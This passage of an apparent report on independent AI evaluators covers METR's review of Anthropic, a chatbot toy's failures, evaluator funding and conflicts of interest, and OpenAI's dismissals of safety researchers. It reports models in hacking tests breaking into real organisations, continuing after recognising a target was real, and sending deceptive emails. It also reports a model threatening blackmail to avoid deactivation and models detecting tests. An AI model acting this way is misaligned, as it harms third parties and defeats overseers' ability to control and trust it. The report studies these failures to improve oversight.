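METR's full report ran to about 100 pages before Anthropic's redactions. The benchmark figures above are mostly the part of the case that METR could publish, and most of the evidence that persuaded it is missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also warns that much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Publishing everything would have let other experts try to interpret the evidence, but it might not have settled the matter.

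Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is some reassurance that METR had not misread the data. It also suggests that Anthropic's leaders knew roughly what METR would find. The company had already published its own speed-up estimates, so the public also knew the general direction of the findings.

People would probably not have learned how close Anthropic thought it might be to its own threshold. Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private risk report to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was literally true of that number, but most readers would have assumed a lower one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main study, METR agreed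 with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends on small differences in counting. If the company's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, just short of the threshold. A slightly higher estimate would put Anthropic over it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR staff who had investigated the Hugging Face attack, read her colleagues' findings and thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold, according to thezvi.

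The study changed some experts' opinions. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The study's effect on Anthropic is less clear. McCandlish promised that in the coming weeks the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its safety framework, and announce new safety and security measures. METR's previous review of an Anthropic risk report had a more definite result. After criticising the evidence in the February report, METR issued an updated review that anticipated changes to the text, and it expected Anthropic to make similar changes in the public version (METR, 2026).

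### A teddy bear taken off sale

A civil society group got a faster response with far less access. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund published test results for four chatbot toys it had bought, one of which could not stay online long enough for a full test. Kumma, a teddy bear from the Singapore-based company FoloToy, performed worst. It ran on an OpenAI model and told the testers where to find knives and matches and how to light a match. In longer conversations it discussed sexually explicit subjects.

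Within days, FoloToy suspended sales of all its products and announced a safety audit, and OpenAI suspended the company's access to its models for breaking its rules. FoloToy may not have known how its bear behaved in long conversations, but it could have found out by testing it. OpenAI already had a rule against this kind of use but does not seem to have acted on it until the testers published their findings. Parents might eventually have noticed what the bear was saying, but only after their children had heard it.

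Three or four toys are far too few to show how common such failures are, but one recorded conversation was enough to show that shops should not sell Kumma, FoloToy's bear, to children. The testers had no say over what happened next. By the end of November FoloToy had put Kumma back on sale, saying it had spent a week reviewing the toy and strengthening its safeguards.

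## What can outside evaluators not cover?

More money would let outside evaluators hire staff, rent computing power and build harder tests, but it would not give them access to a developer's private records or the power to stop it releasing a dangerous model. Money would only partly help with the scientific problem that a model's behaviour in a test may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

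### Staff, costly tests and time

A general-purpose model can cause many kinds of harm, so testing one properly requires experts in many fields. Guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, mention privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, and advise auditors to also examine the company's internal incentives, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Few evaluators could cover that range. Irregular, which runs cybersecurity tests for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, has roughly 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, and METR is smaller. Donations would help, but probably slowly, because METR finds it harder to recruit researchers than to raise money.

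Some tests are expensive to build. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, was asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. Chris Canal, who runs the company, told Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* in July 2026 that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. At one flaw per task, a 40-task benchmark would cost $2 million to $4 million before anyone ran a model on it. One frontier developer dismissed the problem, telling Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would be cheaper, but it could mean letting a model probe real systems during a test.

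Even with funding, outside evaluators may not get enough time to test a model. The AEF-1 standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio had four with OpenAI's Astra model, so it narrowed its assessment, NPR reports. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run at least thousands of simulated attacks, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*.

Testers often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on how much they can use it, Axios reports. Donors could pay for more computing power, but that wouldn't let testers use the model beyond the cap. Only the developer can raise the cap or let the tests start earlier.

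### What only the developer can see

The best map of who evaluates what concerns AI's effects on society, not weapons or sabotage. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 sources that appeared after release. Outsiders alone produced 211 of the later sources and developers alone produced 17. In the other 20, a developer tested both its own and other companies' models. The researchers looked for seven topics:

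- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance for different groups of people
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

The researchers scored the detail of each report from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation and put it in context). Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside studies topic by topic and kept only peer-reviewed papers, so the studies they found were likely to have something detailed to report. A developer's release report could score zero on a topic by leaving it out. The scores also measure how fully a report describes a test, not how good the test was.

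The study is more useful for showing which gaps outsiders can fill. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release. An employee of one commercial developer told the researchers in an anonymous interview that the company played down bias because of the political climate. University researchers can make up for much of this, since anyone with access to a released model can test it for bias, and outsiders often do the most thorough work on the subject.

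Outside evaluators can't make up for missing reports on environmental impact. Developers' reporting on it fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023, and to estimate a model's emissions, outsiders need to know how much computing it used and where. Some computing providers won't disclose even the zip code of their data centres. Reuel and colleagues conclude that only developers can report authoritatively on the origins of their training data, the labour behind content moderation, their costs and their infrastructure. Only 8% of developers' reports covered data and moderation labour, and outsiders had published almost nothing on it. More research grants would do little to change that. An interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

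The researchers left out the work of METR, Apollo and the British institute because it covers other subjects, such as biosecurity, so the study can't show how well outsiders cover the most dangerous capabilities. For these capabilities too, an evaluator can test a released model, for example for knowledge of viruses, without anyone's help. But it needs the company to show it what was removed from the training data, how staff use an unreleased model, whether they feel free to object to a launch, and how often something has gone wrong. Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI now see some of these things, under the terms each company agreed to.

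### No power to compel or to stop

Outside evaluators can't force developers to hand over the documents they ask for. NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no law required developers to use outside evaluators or set how extensive the evaluators' work should be. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies therefore have all the bargaining power. A well-funded evaluator can afford to refuse bad terms, but then it gets no access.

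Outside evaluators are normally less able than governments to judge a model's advice on weapons. A government can compare the model's answers with secret knowledge of how weapons work, as the American centre can in its classified tests. A private evaluator normally has to build its tests from published science and its own staff's expertise. It may be able to tell that a model gives better advice than a textbook, but not whether the advice would work. A government could give a few private testers security clearances, but evaluators can't get them without its approval.

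Outside evaluators also cannot stop a release or order a fix. METR could criticise Anthropic's February risk report but could not make the company change it.

### What a test cannot show

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much" beyond the settings of the test. A chatbot test might consist of making one harmful request and checking whether the model refuses. Anthropic argued in a paper published on 13 November 2026 that such tests may not show how a model behaves in practice, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model may refuse a request at first but comply after the user reframes it several times. Testers can check for this by holding longer conversations, but they cannot try every conversation that millions of users might have.

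Agents make the problem worse because they use tools and sometimes work with other agents, so their results can vary in more ways. Anka Reuel, the lead author of the study of social impacts, told NPR that researchers don't yet know how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex.

Models also increasingly detect that they are being tested. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe they are unobserved. A bigger budget can make tests more realistic, but a more capable model may get better at detecting them. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators have to try to work out how a model that knows it is being observed would act in real-world use.

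Better methods would solve some of the other problems. In July 2025 the British institute criticised tests for scheming, in which a model secretly does things its users don't want. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the institute said many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. In one Anthropic experiment, for example, a model threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid deactivation, but the researchers had closed off its other options. This showed that the model could behave this way, but gave little evidence of how often it would. Researchers in the field replied that the criticism did not apply to all their work, which the institute had itself acknowledged. A separate review of 445 AI evaluations on many subjects found that papers often failed to define what they were measuring and claimed more than their evidence supported.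 Funding for training in experimental design could fix a good deal of that.

There is less agreement about how to fix the rest. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) separates problems that lack scientific consensus from problems where experts agree on the answer but companies haven't put it into practice. Funding can speed up research on an unsettled question, but it can't guarantee an answer before the next model comes out.

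Tests also become less useful as models improve. Axios reports that many frontier models now score so highly on routine cybersecurity tests that the results are little help in judging how capable they are. GPT-6.2 Astra has completed the British institute's hardest simulated attack. Tests of very long tasks are probably the hardest to replace. To find out whether an agent can do a month of skilled work, someone has to design month-long tasks, pay skilled people to attempt them for comparison, and decide how to score the results. By the time the tasks are ready, newer models may be able to do longer ones.

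Testing remains useful despite these limits. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they aren't pursuing any goal far beyond it. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are still among the industry's best evidence of whether a model is safe.

### When the test does the harm

In spring 2026, hacking exercises that Irregular ran for several developers led to real break-ins. Models had to get into the systems of a made-up target, on a network that should have been sealed off from the internet but was open by mistake. In a small number of runs, models found real organisations online and broke into them, in most cases mistaking them for part of the exercise.

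| Developer | What its models broke into | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations | 30 July |
| OpenAI | One website | 4 August |
| Meta | An outside company's service | Early August |
| Google | Three companies' systems | 18 September |

Adding up the table would overcount the victims, because models from more than one developer attacked the same site. That site had the same name as Irregular's made-up company.

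The fullest account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Six of them had led to a break-in. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 got into one company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Each time, it recognised that the company was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. One was at a security company, whose systems the model then entered. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

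Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a tester who watched a small sample would almost certainly have missed them. Irregular adds that the trouble usually started late in a run, after hundreds of steps, and that ordinary monitoring software helps little because a hacking test is full of suspicious activity by design.

Nobody noticed the incidents for a long time. The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Two of the three organisations had not detected anything before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. In a letter to the company, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress complained that nothing in Anthropic's reply to earlier questions suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

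*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular informed the relevant developers in late July. Anthropic says it notified Irregular on 27 July, and OpenAI (2026) says Irregular notified it two days later. But when a reporter asked in early August whether any other clients had the same problem, Irregular would not say, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). Google's case became public six weeks later. Irregular says it timed its own account to follow its clients' statements, out of respect for their processes. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* reports that this account still didn't give the total number of incidents.

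### Whose fault was it?

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. He said in November that the fix was simple and took less than a day, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He must have meant less than a day after discovery, since the fault had gone unnoticed for about three months. Irregular traces the public disclosures to a single test scenario, while Anthropic describes three. The fault the scenarios clearly shared was the open internet connection.

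Constantin argues that the badly configured test environment shows a failure to manage one supplier, not four companies losing control of four models. This is right about the cause, and it makes the events less alarming than four independent escapes would have been, but it doesn't fully excuse the models. Mythos 5 worked out that publishing its software would be wrong if the internet was real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and behaved worse as a result. Evaluators usually worry instead that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

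Anthropic's judgement of the incidents seems to have become harsher. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to act as intended. In a later assessment, it wrote that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Anthropic has far better access to its models than any outsider, so outside evaluators might have missed the problem even with more access.

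A similar incident at the British institute had a different cause. The institute had deliberately connected its test to the internet so models could download tools as a human attacker would, but it had not clearly told them what they were allowed to do there. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions on outside services, and Mythos 5 sent deceptive emails to real software developers. Security monitoring did not prevent the harm, but the institute found it in days instead of months. According to OpenAI, the monitoring picked up unusual activity three days after the test began, and staff contained it within about an hour.

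### What changed afterwards

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, it said at the end of August that it would resume them with tighter containment and monitoring and new rules for outside testers. It also said it was moving 150 product engineers mainly to security work. It added a pre-release test that copies the conditions of the accident, with a faulty setup and no legitimate way to finish the task. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, when it allows internet access, and what should make a tester stop.

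Irregular switched off the affected test, expanded its manual review of what models do, and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to publish a paper on good practice and to check before each run that none of its made-up names belongs to a real organisation.

On 16 October NIST and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for anyone who trains or evaluates AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices advise organisations to expect agents to find any mistake in the setup, to keep agents away from the monitoring systems, to check that containment works before restarting after an incident, and to tell everyone whose systems an agent compromised. Companies can ignore the practices without breaking the law, but the article predicts that they will become a benchmark for reasonable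 care.

Testing contracts may need to change as well. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in SC Media, points out that they tend to cover a particular test and not the evaluator's underlying systems. A client may therefore have no clear right to learn, months later, that a faulty setup affected its results.

Sealing every test off from the internet would prevent many of these accidents but make the results less realistic, because real attackers use the internet. Lahav and the British institute both argue that some tests need controlled internet access. An evaluator that allows this access needs people to watch the runs and a way to shut them down quickly. Money can pay for both, but they will be a heavy expense for a nonprofit with a few dozen staff. Funding alone may not be enough either, since Irregular had raised about $80 million and still missed the fault.

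## Who pays outside evaluators, and does it affect what they say?

Donors fund nonprofits such as METR, while developers often pay commercial evaluators. Governments contribute a little, and some people have proposed a common fund that no developer would control. Nobody has shown that money changed the result of a particular AI evaluation. But in a randomised trial in India, auditors lied much less about factories' pollution after researchers changed who chose, paid and checked them.

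### Donations

METR's first large award came from the Audacious Project, a fundraising initiative based at the conference organisation TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative raised about $38 million for a joint project by METR and the research organisation RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, with about $17 million going to METR. In August 2026 METR announced that donors had committed around $71 million in six months. That is about seven times what the American government's testing centre receives in a year, although METR's donors may pay over several years.

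METR's listed supporters include the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and several pooled charitable funds. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. This rule used to be looser. In an older post in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She gave this as one reason why METR was "not immune from conflicting incentives".

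Her other reason still applies. Developers give METR free access to their models, along with what METR calls "significant free tokens", meaning model usage that would otherwise cost money. This usage can be worth a lot, since the computing credits for the Hugging Face investigation alone came to about $400,000.

Transluce has a similar policy for its pilot at OpenAI. Transluce and its staff accept no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace. Some of this support is hard to avoid, because a developer is unlikely to let an evaluator copy an unreleased model onto the evaluator's computers.

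A nonprofit that refuses developers' money can still depend heavily on one source. Epoch AI tracks AI progress and publishes benchmarks. Its *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. Epoch AI had already received $8.5 million from Coefficient Giving in April 2025 and more than $3 million earlier in 2026.

### Payment by the developer

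Anthropic pays Accenture directly to evaluate it. Anthropic says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. That averages at least $200 million a year from each, more than twice the British institute's annual budget. This investment is not Accenture's fee, and the capacity could include recruitment and training as well as evaluations of Claude.

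Anthropic and Accenture had already formed a joint business group in December 2025 to help other companies use Claude. Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers were also to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that this is the tool's largest deployment.

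Accenture is therefore Anthropic's customer, its business partner and its evaluator. If it reported that Claude was unsafe to use on company systems, it would be warning its own clients about a product its consultants install. A fixed fee wouldn't remove that conflict. But Accenture is a huge company with many other clients, so it could survive losing Anthropic's business more easily than a small testing firm could. It also has an alternative to Claude. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier. That partnership would create much the same conflict if Accenture evaluated OpenAI.

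Anthropic said it would fund Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic had proposed such funding in a policy framework in June 2026. Under the agreement, Accenture can also work for other developers, and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

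Urgency is a decent reason to pay an evaluator directly while no common fund exists, but a weaker reason to choose one with so much other business at stake. Anthropic could probably have given the money to an intermediary and let it choose the evaluator, without waiting for its competitors or the government.

### Pooled funds, levies and government money

Some government money already reaches evaluators, so Stanciuc's statement that neither pooled nor government funding exists yet is slightly too strong. METR lists the British institute among its donors and gets a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European Commission's AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. But these payments go to one organisation and don't amount to a system for funding evaluations of every major developer.

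*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for such a system. Under the plan, the law would require AI companies to pay an evaluation fee in advance, based on the amount of work involved. An administrator independent of both companies and evaluators would collect the fees and hire an evaluator for each job.

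Evaluators would bid by submitting a test plan. The administrator would reject inadequate plans before comparing prices, so a poor test could not win by being cheapest. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or without the right qualifications, but it could not choose the one it preferred. The administrator would pay evaluators as they completed agreed stages of the work, and would not pay them more for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Part of the fund would be set aside for repeating tests and responding to incidents, and companies could not block that spending.

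Other industries already have compulsory fees like this. American public companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies pay fees towards the US government's review of their medicines. Britain's financial regulator can make a firm pay for an independent review of its own conduct.

The closest voluntary model is probably Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. Meta initially put $130 million, meant to last six years, into an irrevocable trust, so it can't take the money back if it dislikes the board's decisions. But the board still relies on Meta to add money to the trust. An AI developer could set up a similar trust without a new law, and this would protect its evaluators from sudden funding cuts, at least until the money ran low.

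Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies their plan needs, including the fund administrator, do not exist yet. Some of the group work for evaluation organisations that might receive money from such a fund, which gives them an interest in the proposal but doesn't make their reasoning wrong.

### How money can bend a finding

An evaluator that a developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient if it wants to be hired again. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Agencies ended up giving top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages.

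An AI evaluator could please a client without writing anything false, because testing less thoroughly for dangerous capabilities usually makes a model look safer. Readers would struggle to tell whether a reassuring score came from an evaluator that wanted to keep a client, one that wanted to save money, or a careful one that tested a safe model. OpenAI offers to pay evaluators regardless of what they find, but it still decides whom to hire next time.

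Donors are more likely to influence which questions an evaluator asks. A donor who fears an AI catastrophe will probably fund tests for sabotage before tests for discrimination, which may help explain why none of GPT-5's private testers focused on discrimination. Such a donor might also welcome alarming findings. Developers have the opposite incentive, so it is useful for evaluators with different kinds of funding to examine the same company. An evaluator with many donors can also risk annoying one of them.

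Donors may have stakes in developers too. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is among the critics who doubt METR's independence because of its links to people who invest in Anthropic or work there, The Straits Times reports. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but this doesn't fully answer the point about investors, since a person can own part of a company without working there. METR's published work on Anthropic doesn't appear to favour the company, as it said Anthropic's public risk report understated how much the company was speeding up, although faster progress isn't bad news for Anthropic's investors.

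Free computing gives developers less influence over a well-funded evaluator than it might seem. METR could buy ordinary access to released models if developers stopped giving it away, but it can't buy access to unreleased ones. METR has acknowledged that fear of discouraging future invitations affected some of its drafting after the Hugging Face attack. This is probably the clearest evidence of outside pressure on an AI evaluator's wording, and the pressure came from the need for access rather than from a fee.

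An evaluator that refuses payment can still lack full editorial control. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR approved the final text and disclosed the arrangement, so readers can take it into account.

People who work for evaluators have their own interests. Evaluators and developers hire from the same small group of researchers, and someone who hopes for a job at OpenAI has a reason not to antagonize the company. Someone who used to work there, as Barnes did, may know where to look for problems but may also have friends there. Evaluators could ban staff from moving to a developer for a year or two, but that would make recruitment even harder.

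Owners of commercial firms may also hope to sell them. If they see developers or developers' business partners as possible buyers, they have a reason to avoid offending those companies long before anyone makes an offer. Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI, and Accenture agreed to buy Faculty months before Faculty took charge of the work at Anthropic. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so it doesn't have this problem in the same form.

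### A trial with pollution auditors

These effects are hard to measure in AI because there is rarely a second, independent result to compare with an evaluator's report. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that had such a comparison. The researchers ran it with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

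Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year and measured pollutants in the plants' air and water. The regulator could disqualify an auditor for filing an inaccurate report, and an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

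The sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
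- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old system, to find out how honest its auditors were.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
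| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| The colleges' readings for airborne particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors seem to have favoured figures that would pass without attracting attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the gap between 39% and 14% shows that some auditors were still making up readings.

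Pollution also fell at plants under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants. That is a modest drop relative to how widely readings vary. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made most of the reductions.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that the false reports were due more to the terms of the work than to a few crooked firms.

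The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy pay helped on its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts reinforced one another. Without checks, auditors could take a higher fee and still invent readings, and even with checks, they could win business through a reputation for leniency unless they were assigned at random. So a common fund for AI evaluation that copied only the payment system might achieve much less than the trial did.

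### What AI could copy

Payment through a common fund is the easiest part to copy. Developers can afford it, and an administrator could set fees in advance. A flat fee wouldn't work because AI tests vary much more in cost than pollution readings. A hard cybersecurity test may need expensive unpublished software flaws, while a reviewer who only reads a risk report mainly needs time. The administrator would have to set a different fee for each kind of work, high enough that evaluators didn't lose money by being thorough.

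Random assignment could only partly work for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, all qualified to take the same measurements. AI has only a few evaluators for each subject, and assigning a biology specialist to look for deception would make no sense. An administrator could rotate the work among the qualified few, and developers could still screen staff for security. But developers would have to agree to give up choosing their evaluators, whereas in Gujarat the regulator told the plants which auditor to use.

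Repeat checks are more promising. A second evaluator could redo a random fifth of the tests. In one respect this would be easier than checking pollution, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model, while the smoke from a chimney changes from day to day. The first evaluator would have to share its methods, and the developer would have to allow the extra access. Two honest testers may still get different scores if one is better at drawing out what the model can do, so a gap would be a reason to investigate rather than proof of bias. A second team could not rerun a judgement such as METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, but it could examine the same evidence.

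Accuracy pay is the hardest to copy, because no instrument can measure the danger of an AI model the way the colleges in Gujarat could measure pollutants. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal that might help, in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. In AI, a fund could plant a known fault in a test model, or a false entry in a set of records, and reward evaluators who found it. This would catch evaluators who weren't really looking, although planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

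Even copying Gujarat's audit reform in full would probably improve honesty less than it did there, because Gujarat's auditors were inventing data on a large scale. It would change least for evaluators such as METR, which already take no fees and worry more about losing access. It would probably help most with commercial evaluators that depend on developers for repeat business.

Gujarat's plants also had a strong reason to respond to honest reports. In the year before the trial, about a tenth of those that filed audits had their utilities cut off at least once. AI evaluators' reports aren't backed by such penalties, so more honest findings might not make developers any safer unless customers, the public or a government acted on them.

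## What weakens outside evaluators?

Even a well-funded evaluator with a signed agreement can miss a great deal if the developer's staff are afraid to talk to it. If testers have no agreement, the company can close their accounts or threaten to sue them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, including in work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The three, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, all worked on safety. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

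The fullest account of the dismissals is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal article. On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks, OpenAI began to investigate the leak. Its security team called in several employees and asked three of them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had set the messaging app Signal to automatically delete their chats with an outside safety researcher. Balesni says the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, whom METR had hired to help analyse the Hugging Face records. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three employees.

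OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not its only reason for the firings. It said in a statement on 9 October that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, that it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) prints the statement in full. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their dealings with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

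Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. He points out that talking to METR was his job. He had used both Signal and OpenAI's internal Slack to talk to Greenblatt, and he calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. He had sent Greenblatt a proposal that developers should avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the subject with Greenblatt and that he removed confidential details before sharing the document.

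Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks Wang did wrong.

### What remains unproven

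Nobody has shown publicly that any of the three leaked anything, or that OpenAI dismissed them for their views on safety. All three deny leaking, and Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. OpenAI had possible motives for dismissing them over their views, because Korbak had argued inside the company that METR would get too little access, and all three had recently expressed alarm in public. But it had tolerated quite harsh criticism from them. In September, Korbak wrote that he was very happy to be allowed to say that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did.

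OpenAI could make its case much stronger by telling the three safety researchers it fired which information it says they mishandled and which rule it says they broke. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi finds the researchers' account more believable but accepts that a company may have legal and ethical reasons not to discuss a dismissal in public. Those reasons don't explain why OpenAI would withhold the details from the researchers themselves, if it did.

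### Are employees afraid to talk?

METR lost its main technical contact at OpenAI and another researcher who had worked on the same investigation. Beyond this documented effect, the larger fear is that the remaining staff will say less. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang's worry that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

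This is second-hand evidence from people in a dispute with the company. This kind of harm also leaves few traces, since an evaluator can't count the conversations that employees decided not to have. An anonymous survey of OpenAI's safety staff would be better evidence, particularly if an outsider ran it.

Balesni and Korbak worried that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR, but in November it signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators. The agreements gave evaluators much less than the employee-like access Sam Altman had promised. The dismissals may not explain the limited access, because according to Balesni's account in thezvi, evaluators were already bargaining over small improvements in access the week he left.

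In an open letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that nobody has to guess the limits. The request seems right whoever is telling the truth about the dismissals. If the three broke a clear rule, OpenAI loses little by publishing it, and if the rule was unclear, other employees could break it by accident. OpenAI could copy Anthropic's rule for METR, which lets employees share anything outside a few named categories.

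### Testing without permission

Many testers use ordinary accounts without negotiating with the developer, and so accept terms of service that may forbid their tests. Red teams have to try to bypass a model's safeguards to find out whether they work, but OpenAI's terms have barred users from bypassing its safety measures, and Anthropic's usage policy has barred jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) without permission.

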